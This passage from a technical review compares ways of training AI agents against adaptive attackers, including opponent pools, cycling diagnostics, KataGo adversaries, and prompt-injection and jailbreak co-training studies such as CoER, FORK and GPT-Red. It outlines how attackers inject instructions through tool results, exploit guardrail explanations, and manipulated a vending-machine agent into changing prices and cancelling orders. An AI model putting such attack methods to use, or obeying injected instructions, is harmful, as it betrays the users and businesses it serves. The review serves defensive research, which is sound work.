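| ARLAS | Past attackers | Successful attacks on AgentDojo | 6.6% | 5.4% | Unclear; three seeds of an unspecified kind |
| DACE | Replay of old attacks | Harmful replies on WildJailbreak | 16.0% | 6.8% | One |
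| IB-RL | Separate rewards | Profiles with at least one successful call in three | 38.0% | 89.6% | One |
| CoER | Final supervised stage | Tasks completed safely, three evaluation seeds | 54.84% | 76.24% | One |

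## Whether cycling is the problem that opponent pools cure

Developers often keep old opponents in training to prevent cycling. In *Digital Red Queen*, for example, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that compete for control of a simulated computer. They trained each new program against all the earlier winners to keep the programs from cycling.

An agent can get worse through forgetting or overfitting as well as cycling. Forgetting and overfitting have other remedies, so a developer who knows which problem the agent has may not need an opponent pool.

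### Telling the failures apart

Most of the information comes from cross-play. Let M(i, j) be the success rate of agent i against simulator j, where agent i is the checkpoint that trained against simulator i. Forgetting is how far an agent falls short of the best earlier agent against the same simulator:

forgetting(i, j) = (highest M(k, j) for any earlier agent k) − M(i, j)

Here is an invented run:

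| | First simulator | Second simulator | Third simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Second agent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third agent | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The third agent's forgetting against the first simulator is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. That agent still has the highest average, 0.7 compared with 0.5 for the first agent, so the developer might reasonably accept the loss.

Noise inflates this measure, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose five earlier agents are exactly as good as the current one, and each score has a standard error of 0.035, which is about right for 200 calls. The formula would then give forgetting of 0.04 on average, even though the agent has lost nothing. Testing the best earlier agent again on fresh calls removes this bias.

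Overfitting compares an agent's training partner with held-out simulators:

overfitting(i) = M(i, i) − (average success of agent i against held-out simulators)

| | First simulator | Second simulator | Third simulator | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second agent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third agent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Every agent in this table overfits by 0.3, and none has forgotten anything. A pool of these three simulators wouldn't help the third agent, which already handles them all equally well.

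Cycling requires two things together. The agent loses again to a tactic that it had learned to handle, and its own behaviour returns to an earlier form. The banking example does both when each side trains against only the latest opponent:

| | First simulator: impostor | Second: alarming story | Third: hurried customer | Fourth: impostor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: hands over | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
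| Second agent: asks questions | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Third agent: acts at once | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Fourth agent: hands over | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The fourth agent has returned to the first agent's habit. It handles only 30% of alarming stories, although the second agent handled 90%. Success against the first simulator falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and then rises back to 0.9, whereas in the forgetting example it only falls.

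Matching rows of success rates suggest that an agent has returned to old behaviour but don't prove it, since different behaviours could produce the same rates. A developer can check by giving every saved agent the same opening messages and comparing which tools they choose.

Training can also collapse: the model's replies shrink to a few stock phrases, and it succeeds less often against both old and new opponents. Collapse describes IB-RL's run without its safeguards better than cycling does. The salesperson's replies turned into repetitive templates, and its reward was still falling when Wang and colleagues stopped the run. If the salesperson had been cycling, its reward would have recovered each time it found a habit that suited the current customer.

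### When best responses can cycle

We can split each success rate into four parts:

M(i, j) = μ + r_i + c_j + e_ij

Here μ is the average of the whole table, and r_i and c_j are how far the averages for agent i and simulator j lie above μ. The remainder, e_ij, is the interaction, which depends on the particular pairing. In the forgetting example, μ is 0.6, the third agent is 0.1 better than average, and the first simulator is 0.2 easier than average. These add up to 0.9, but the actual success rate is 0.7, so the interaction is −0.2.

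Without any interaction, best responses cannot cycle. For any two agents i and k,

M(i, j) − M(k, j) = r_i − r_k

and the right-hand side doesn't depend on j. The agent with the highest r_i is therefore best against every simulator, and it never gains by switching to another habit. In the same way, if the simulator wants the agent to fail, the tactic with the lowest c_j is best against every agent. Each side makes at most one useful switch and then stays put. The agent's half of the proof doesn't use the simulator's reward, so it still holds when the simulator also earns points for realism.

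The banking example's original three-by-three table is entirely interaction, since every row and column has the same average.

Interaction is necessary for a cycle but not sufficient. In the forgetting example, interaction accounts for 29% of the variation (measured by sums of squares), yet best responses soon settle on the third agent and the third simulator, each of which is the best choice against the other. More generally, an agent is best against every simulator if its average lead over each rival is more than twice the largest interaction.

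For the symmetric games that Balduzzi and colleagues study, this split is the same as their split into transitive and cyclic parts. There, μ is zero and each player's column average is the negative of its row average, so the row and column parts combine into a difference in ratings, r_i − r_j. This difference is the transitive part, and the interaction is the cyclic part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to people's preferences among chatbot replies, which can also be cyclic. Its model gives each reply a separate rating, and a reply with a high enough rating beats every reply in a cycle.

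The ratings depend on which checkpoints are in the table. Adding ten near-copies of one simulator would change every agent's average, and therefore the measured share of interaction. But if the table had no interaction to begin with, adding the copies would not create any.

Training in small steps doesn't prevent cycling by itself. In the replicator dynamic, a standard model of gradual learning, a strategy's share grows when it does better than average against the current opponent. Lechon-Alonso and colleagues explain that in a zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every strategy, as in the banking example, the shares keep returning arbitrarily close to their starting values. If some strategies are always worse than others, they die out first, and any cycling continues among the remaining strategies.

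The amount of cycling may also depend on skill. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) compare many real games to a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where everyone plays badly, wide in the middle, and narrow again near the peak, where few strategies remain. If conversations with customers are like this, an agent would need past opponents mainly in the middle of its training.

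Digital Red Queen's results are what one would expect near the narrow peak of a spinning top. Programs from a single round of training were specialists, each beating only about 28% of a set of human-written programs. Over many rounds against all past winners, the programs became more general, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. However, these programs compete by attacking each other's code and have no user to serve.

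### A salesperson that got worse with a fixed customer

Two of IB-RL's diagnostics bear on cycling. In the first, Wang and colleagues ran conversations between saved versions of the customer and the salesperson as it was before reinforcement learning. They converted the customers' messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared each version's average embedding. The similarity was about 0.74 between early and late customers and about 0.86 among late customers.

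If the customer had returned to its old behaviour, some late versions should have resembled the early ones about as closely as they resembled one another. The result therefore gives no sign of such a return. The test is coarse, because two customers can use different tactics and still have similar average messages.

The researchers also conclude that the customer explored varied behaviour without collapsing into stock replies. Average embeddings can't show this, because a customer late in training that gave everyone the same answer could have the same average embedding as one that gave many different answers.

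For the second diagnostic, Wang and colleagues tested saved versions of the salesperson with a fixed simulator that had only learned to imitate real customers. A salesperson trained against a fixed customer improved and then levelled off, while IB-RL's salesperson improved and then got worse. They describe this as tracking a moving target, since the salesperson was adapting to a customer that kept changing.

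It is also forgetting by the formula above. The learning customer started from an imitation model too, so the salesperson probably got worse with a customer similar to its first opponent. The full system included the opponent pool, which didn't prevent this loss. However, past customers took part in only a fifth of the training iterations, and the earliest ones may have dropped out because the pool had a size limit.

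The loss may have been worth it, because this salesperson did better with held-out customers than any of the salespeople trained against fixed ones. The researchers could test whether the loss was avoidable by briefly retraining the final salesperson with the fixed simulator. If its old success returned and it still did well with newer customers, training had overwritten a skill the salesperson could have kept. If it then did worse with newer customers, the two kinds of customer probably need different habits.

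### Win rates that don't need a cycle to explain them

RL-ADA's alternating win rates exactly fit a model with no interaction, in which each agent has a fixed strength and each simulator a fixed difficulty. Only one side changed between consecutive matches, so we can credit the whole change in win rate to that side. The second agent is then 0.09 better than the first, and the third is 0.08 better than the second. The second simulator is 0.12 harder than the first, and the third is 0.02 harder than the second.

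The model has as many adjustable numbers as there were matches, so it would fit any other five win rates just as well. A sequence like this therefore can't reveal interaction, however many calls each match contains.

The same model predicts that, without interaction, the final agent should win 0.76 of its calls against the first simulator, which is the missing match. A much lower win rate would suggest forgetting. But the prediction combines three noisy win rates and the new match would add a fourth, so only a result below about 0.45 would be convincing.

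The simulator's opening lines are only weak evidence of a return to old behaviour, even though the last match had exactly the same mix of direct and vague openings as the second. Narayanan and colleagues used the same simulator checkpoint in the first two matches, and its count of direct openings still rose from 25 to 34. The agent can't have caused this rise, because the simulator speaks first. With only about 50 lines per match, changes of this size are probably noise.

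*CoDeL* (2026) reports steadier results from an experiment on injected instructions. Over ten rounds in which both sides adapted, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. In the banking cycle, success measured at the same point in every round never changes, so a decline this large suggests that the defender improved in general. The attacker could also learn, since its success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2% against a frozen defender. These tests pair the latest attacker with the latest defender, so they don't show whether an older attacker could still succeed.

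In *CHASE* (2026), by contrast, average attack success rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds of jailbreak training. The defender does not seem to have been losing old defences, because the successful attacks became much less convincing, falling from 4.79 to 2.38 on a five-point scale, and the families of attack kept the same ranking. The ranking should have changed if the defender had been cycling, since it would have given up one defence for another.

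### A cross-play table with interaction but no clear cycle

In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) report something closer to the test that RL-ADA lacks. They train a guardrail, a model that approves or blocks each action a tool-using agent proposes. An attacker rewrites the user's messages and the tool outputs, and can read the guardrail's explanations of blocked actions. The guardrail and the attacker both learn by revising written lists of skills, while their weights stay fixed. Each faces past opponents in proportions chosen much as in PSRO, with a small share for every checkpoint.

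The researchers updated the attacker and the guardrail four times each, then tested every attacker against every guardrail on the 65 training scenarios. The attackers' average success rate fell from 51.0% against the initial guardrail to 32.7% against the guardrail from the second update, and later updates brought no further improvement. Much of the guardrail's early progress therefore applied to attackers in general.

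Which attacker was strongest also depended on the guardrail. The third attacker was strongest against the initial guardrail and its first two updates, the second attacker against the third update, and the fourth attacker against the last update.

The reported figures imply some forgetting. The second attacker succeeded 31.2% of the time against the second guardrail. The fourth attacker succeeded 39.1% of the time against the third guardrail, and the second attacker did at least as well. The second attacker's success rate therefore rose by at least 7.9 points from one guardrail to the next, even though the guardrail was training against a mixture of past attackers. A rise of 7.9 points is about five scenarios, so it could be chance.

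The figures don't establish a cycle, though. The third attacker is the best response to the second guardrail, succeeding 35.9% of the time. Against that attacker, the second guardrail does better than the initial one, the first update or the third. Unless the last guardrail does better still, neither side would gain by switching, so a sequence of best responses would stop at this pair. Some of these comparisons were decided by a single scenario, so a larger test might give a different result.

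Training against past opponents still seemed to help. On Man and colleagues' main benchmark, attacks succeeded 36.2% of the time when the agent had trained against only the latest opponent, compared with 31.1% for the full method, which also used earlier ones. Training against an attacker that never learned gave 35.8%, so an adapting attacker helped only when combined with its earlier versions. Each figure comes from one training run. If the benefit is real, it probably comes from something other than stopping a cycle, such as more varied practice. CoER's results suggest the same, since Zhang and colleagues found that training against old opponents strengthened the attacker more clearly than the agent.

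### Attackers that narrow without cycling

An opponent can also become less useful by repeating itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed this in jailbreak training, and two studies from November 2026 examine it in detail. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together in three separate runs, rewarding the attacker only for success.

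To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 test requests and averaged the distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request. After 24 attacker updates, this distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its value for the untrained attacker. The attacks had also grown longer, and longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the distance fell less, to about 70%.

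At the same time, the share of requests for which the first attack worked rose from almost zero before training to between 58% and 81% by the end. One broad style of attack grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end.

The defender was also learning in all three runs, so this study couldn't show whether co-training caused the narrowing. The attacker might have lost variety because the defender kept closing off its options. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by comparing a run in which both sides trained with one in which the defender stayed frozen. A third run halved the attacker's learning rate. The table gives the attacker's remaining variety, where 1 means as varied as the untrained attacker.

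| | After 12 attacker updates | After 24 attacker updates |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides train | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Both sides train, attacker at half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker narrowed even when the defender never changed, so co-training isn't necessary for narrowing. A learning defender seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six updates, but the delay is less certain because each version ran only once. The first two runs had identical settings until the defender's first update, and their variety already differed by 0.16 at that point. The defender's updates were also small, so more intensive defender training might have had a larger effect.

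The attacker's reward is a more likely cause. Attacks that resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, whether or not the defender had just trained. Successful attacks were also less varied than attacks overall at all 72 updates of the three earlier runs. Rewarding only success probably pushes the attacker towards methods that already work, though Tava didn't test this by changing the reward.

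The frozen run also shows that a return to old behaviour isn't enough to diagnose cycling. Its attacker alternated between two dominant styles late in training, but the defender stayed the same throughout, so the switches could not have been caused by anything the defender learned.

When an attacker narrows to fewer tactics, the agent training against it can forget how to handle the tactics it no longer uses. A pool can counter this if it includes checkpoints from before the attacker lost its variety. A pool of only the most recent checkpoints would be mostly near-copies. The earliest checkpoints are varied but rarely succeed, so the most useful ones may come from the middle of training. In the run where both sides trained, the attacker after eight updates could break the original defender on 24 of the 26 test requests within eight attempts, and its attacks were still at least as varied as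 at the start.

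## Whether protection against old opponents extends to new ones

A pool can replay varied attacks from earlier training, but it can't supply an attack that no attacker has tried. Suppose the bank's agent has learned the equal mixture of habits, which succeeds 60% of the time against hurried customers, alarming stories and impostors. Then a new kind of caller claims to work in the bank's fraud department and asks the agent to reverse a payment. If acting at once succeeds in 20% of these calls, asking questions in 30% and handing over in 40%, the mixture succeeds in only 30%. The agent would still succeed 60% of the time in tests against its old simulators, because it has forgotten nothing.

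Saved simulators often share a base model and a training run, so they probably leave out many of the same tactics. Training against them can still help with new callers if the agent learns a general rule. For example, an agent that never moves money without a code sent to the customer's phone will stop most impostors, including those with stories that did not appear in training. One that has only learned to distrust stories about lost phones will miss impostors who tell other stories, but it would score just as well against a pool of lost-phone impostors.

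### Go programs that lose to weak players

The clearest evidence of this difference comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program, learned to play at a superhuman level mostly through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary won more than 97% of games.

The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges one kind of position, in which KataGo's stones form a ring around some of the adversary's stones and the adversary then surrounds the ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo misses many chances to save the ring and still predicts a win long after the game is lost. The same attack beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts can carry it out unaided.

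KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions based on the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that this stopped the original adversary but not new ones. One new adversary used a larger ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another exploited an unrelated mistake to beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 search steps per move.

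The researchers also alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Games from all earlier rounds stayed in its training data, so the data worked much like an archive. The final program beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but not later ones.

| Adversary | Final program's search steps per move | Games the adversary won |
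|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary, trained further from the eighth | 65,536 | 42% |
| New adversary, trained from an early checkpoint | 512 | 81% |
| The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The defence did help. With 4,096 steps of search, the original adversary beat the undefended KataGo 97% of the time, while the new one beat the final program only 4% of the time. However, the ninth adversary still won 42% of games when the program searched 16 times as much. An opponent from the training run can therefore be a harder test than one trained almost from scratch, so a developer should try both.

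Nearly all the successful adversaries used some version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues note that people find the versions about equally easy to defend against, but learning to defend against one didn't reliably protect the program against the next. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so the program's problem was too few new opponents rather than forgetting old ones. The researchers suggest that PSRO might discover and remove such weaknesses, but they didn't test it.

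A different kind of neural network didn't solve the problem either. The researchers trained a Go program that uses the transformer design found in language models, and an adversary adapted to it won 78% of games. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against this program, won 2.5%. The researchers suspect that self-play is the common cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself is unlikely to explore such positions.

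These results may not apply to the current KataGo, which has continued training since May 2024. They are still discouraging for a bank, because Go limits an adversary to legal moves while a caller can say anything. But the bank can describe a new fraud to a language model in a sentence, which it could not do with KataGo.

### How CoER's final agent handles further attacks

In CoER's main test, the final agent almost always resists the attacker. Zhang and colleagues then froze the agent and tested it in two other ways.

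In one test, four attackers saved during training each attempted 1,187 cases twice. The table shows the cumulative percentage of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. It includes the agents from the earlier comparison between examples collected under fixed templates and those collected under saved attackers.

| Agent before imitation | Examples | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
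|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Fixed attacks | 15.00 | 18.45 | 21.31 | 23.00 |
| Original model | Saved attackers | 5.98 | 8.34 | 10.45 | 11.96 |
| Co-trained | Fixed attacks | 9.01 | 11.71 | 13.90 | 15.00 |
| Co-trained (final CoER agent) | Saved attackers | 0.25 | 1.26 | 3.12 | 4.97 |

CoER's agent does best throughout, but its failure rate rises about twentyfold over eight attempts. The first attempt succeeded in three cases, and the other seven added 56 more, an average of eight each, so some of them must have been more effective than the first. A fraudster can also call a bank more than once. A test with a single attacker and one attempt therefore makes the agent look safer than it is.

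In the other test, the researchers froze the agent and continued training an attacker from a checkpoint saved during co-training. The attacker's success rate began at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% (seven successes) and then fell to between 0.19% and 0.35%. This is encouraging, but the attacker may have had too few successes to learn from. If successes were as rare in training as at the start of this test, about 63% of batches of 128 attempts would contain none.

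All these attackers also share the agent's base model and come from the same co-training run, which supplied the attacks for the agent's final stage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models might expose weaknesses that these miss. Their main attacker succeeded only 0.84% of the time against GPT-5.4, which had no part in CoER's training, so a model can resist this attacker without having trained against it.

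### CoER on outside benchmarks

Tests from outside the project show smaller gains. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at each stage of CoER's training.

| Test | Original model | After co-training | Final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoER's own attacker | 41.3 | 25.8 | 0.2 |
| AgentLAB, attacks by GPT-5.4 | 37.4 | 15.8 | 14.1 |
| InjecAgent, plain attacks | 7.5 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| InjecAgent, strengthened attacks | 22.7 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
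| AgentDojo, one standard template | 13.3 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| AgentDyn, one standard template | 31.8 | 17.1 | 2.5 |

AgentLAB is the most informative of these because its attacker belongs to another model family and can revise a failed attack once. After the final supervised stage, attacks by CoER's own attacker almost never succeeded, but GPT-5.4's attacks succeeded in only 16 fewer of 949 cases, a difference that could be chance. Most of the protection against GPT-5.4 came from co-training. The supervised stage also made the agent more useful, raising the share of tasks it completed safely from 70.4% to 77.1%.

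On InjecAgent, by contrast, where the attacks are fixed texts, the final stage prevented most of those that still worked after co-training. Perhaps imitation taught the agent to ignore planted instructions that look familiar, while GPT-5.4 can write unfamiliar ones. The AgentDojo and AgentDyn results are weaker evidence about new attacks, since each test uses a single template on the kinds of task that CoER was built around.

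None of these outside tests included the agent trained without past opponents, so they support CoER as a whole but can't show whether its pool of old attackers helped against new ones.

The extra protection may also make the agent worse at ordinary tasks. With no attack present, the original model completed 15 of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and the final agent completed 11. Sixteen tasks is a very small sample, and the completion rate across all seven settings was unchanged, but a bank would want to check for this drop before deploying the agent.

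### OpenAI's attacker and the model trained on its attacks

In July 2026, OpenAI reported a much larger experiment. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained GPT-Red with about as much compute as OpenAI used for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red's opponents were a varied group of OpenAI's models, including its most robust ones up to GPT-5.5.

The researchers built most training environments from ordinary tasks, such as browsing the web, reading email and writing code. GPT-Red could change one tool result or a few unprotected files. It could also try an attack on the defender, see the response and revise the attack before submitting it. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke the rules.

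An early version of the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. When the researchers took attacks that had succeeded against one defender and replayed them on the other eight, many failed, so the attacker had evidently learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

Attackers also did better with more effort at the time of the attack. With the same number of queries to the defender, attackers that revised one attack succeeded more often than attackers that made independent attempts, and their lead grew with more queries. In smaller experiments, attackers from later in training did better against nearly every saved defender, and defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust on held-out tests than those trained against a frozen attacker. But the researchers didn't repeat the full run with fewer opponents or environments, so they can't say how much each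 contributed.

GPT-Red's skills carried over to new targets. It found more working attacks than human experts in scenarios from a 2025 public competition. It also manipulated a real vending-machine business run by an AI agent, changing a price, ordering an expensive item and cancelling another customer's order.

OpenAI then included GPT-Red's attacks in GPT-5.6's training. This resembles training on an archive, because another model had written the attacks.

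| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and types of task left out of training | Resisted more than 50% on every test, and up to 89% |
| GPT-Red attacking live in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded |
| Human-written attacks from the competition | None succeeded, after correcting one grading error |

Results on the left-out tasks are good evidence that protection can extend beyond what was used in training. These tasks included all agentic coding, and the researchers trained on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the strongest for testing. Grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some of these tests.

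The perfect result against human attacks is less convincing because people wrote those attacks in 2025 for earlier models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. The live attacker could adapt, but it was the same GPT-Red whose attacks GPT-5.6 had trained on. A newly trained attacker built on another company's model would have been a harder test, as would people who could keep revising their attacks.

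Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved. GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. Of these, multi-turn attacks matter most for a bank, because an adversarial customer can build up a story over a whole call.

### A test that would separate the five views

A decisive test would train the same agent against five opponents: the latest simulator, a mixture of past simulators, a managed population, an archive of tactics and a frozen simulator. All five runs would start from the same simulator, already trained on real customers, and use the same tools and scoring rules.

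Each method would have the same number of dialogues, say 100,000, including any used to choose opponents. Filling a ten-by-ten cross-play table with 200 dialogues per pairing would use a fifth of the population method's dialogues, while training against the frozen simulator could use every dialogue to train the agent. The researchers should also report how much compute each method uses, because dialogues with large models take more.

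Each method also needs several complete training runs. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, six runs per method, or 30 in total, would give almost a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference after correcting for the ten comparisons between methods. The researchers would have to decide in advance which checkpoint to test from each run, so that they couldn't pick the one with the best results.

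They would then freeze the 30 agents and test each in three ways:

- **Old opponents.** Every agent would face saved simulators from its own run and from the other methods' runs. Using only one method's simulators would favour the agent that had practised against them, as happened with CoER and ARLAS.
- **New opponents.** A simulator from another model family would train against each frozen agent, with several restarts and the same budget each time. It should first learn from examples of successful attacks, so that it wins often enough to keep learning. The researchers would also train an old simulator further, since that produced the harder test in Go. They would record the agent's worst result, counting only calls that a competent human could have handled.
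- **Real users.** Ordinary customers would bring routine problems, and paid testers would try to defraud the agent using invented accounts. The testers should be allowed several calls each, so that they can learn from their failures.

The five views predict different results. If the latest simulator is enough, the agent trained against it should resist both old tactics and new simulators at least as well as the other agents do. If a pool mainly prevents forgetting, its agent should lead against old simulators but not against new ones. The agent trained against a managed population should have its largest lead against new simulators, because the population's exploiters search for unfamiliar weaknesses. An archive should match the pool unless stored tactics lose too much of the old simulators' skill. The agent trained against the frozen simulator might do best with ordinary customers and worst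 with the testers, and the bank would then have to decide how much each group matters.

The tests with people would be expensive. At success rates around 60%, each method would need about 1,500 calls for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, before allowing for differences between training runs. The researchers could save money by running these tests only on the two or three most promising methods.

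Existing studies have met parts of this design, but none has combined them.

| Part of the test | Closest existing work | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | Pahwa and colleagues compared a single pair with a population | A pool of past opponents and a long conversation |
| Several training runs | Bullwinkel and colleagues used three random seeds | A comparison of different ways to choose opponents |
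| Old opponents | Yu and colleagues tested DACE on old attacks with and without replay | Repeated training runs |
| Newly trained opponents | Tseng and colleagues in Go; Zhang and colleagues with injected instructions | Conversations with users; in CoER's case, an attacker from outside the training run |
| Another model family | Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as an attacker | An attacker trained to exploit the agent |
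| Real users | Suh and colleagues tested assistants with 283 people | Training against past opponents, and users who try to defraud the agent |

Teams that have kept their final agents could run the test against new opponents without repeating the original training. For IB-RL, this would mean training a new customer against the final salesperson and against the one trained with frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro. If IB-RL's lead disappeared, its better results with GPT-5.5's customers would be weak evidence of an advantage with customers who adapt.
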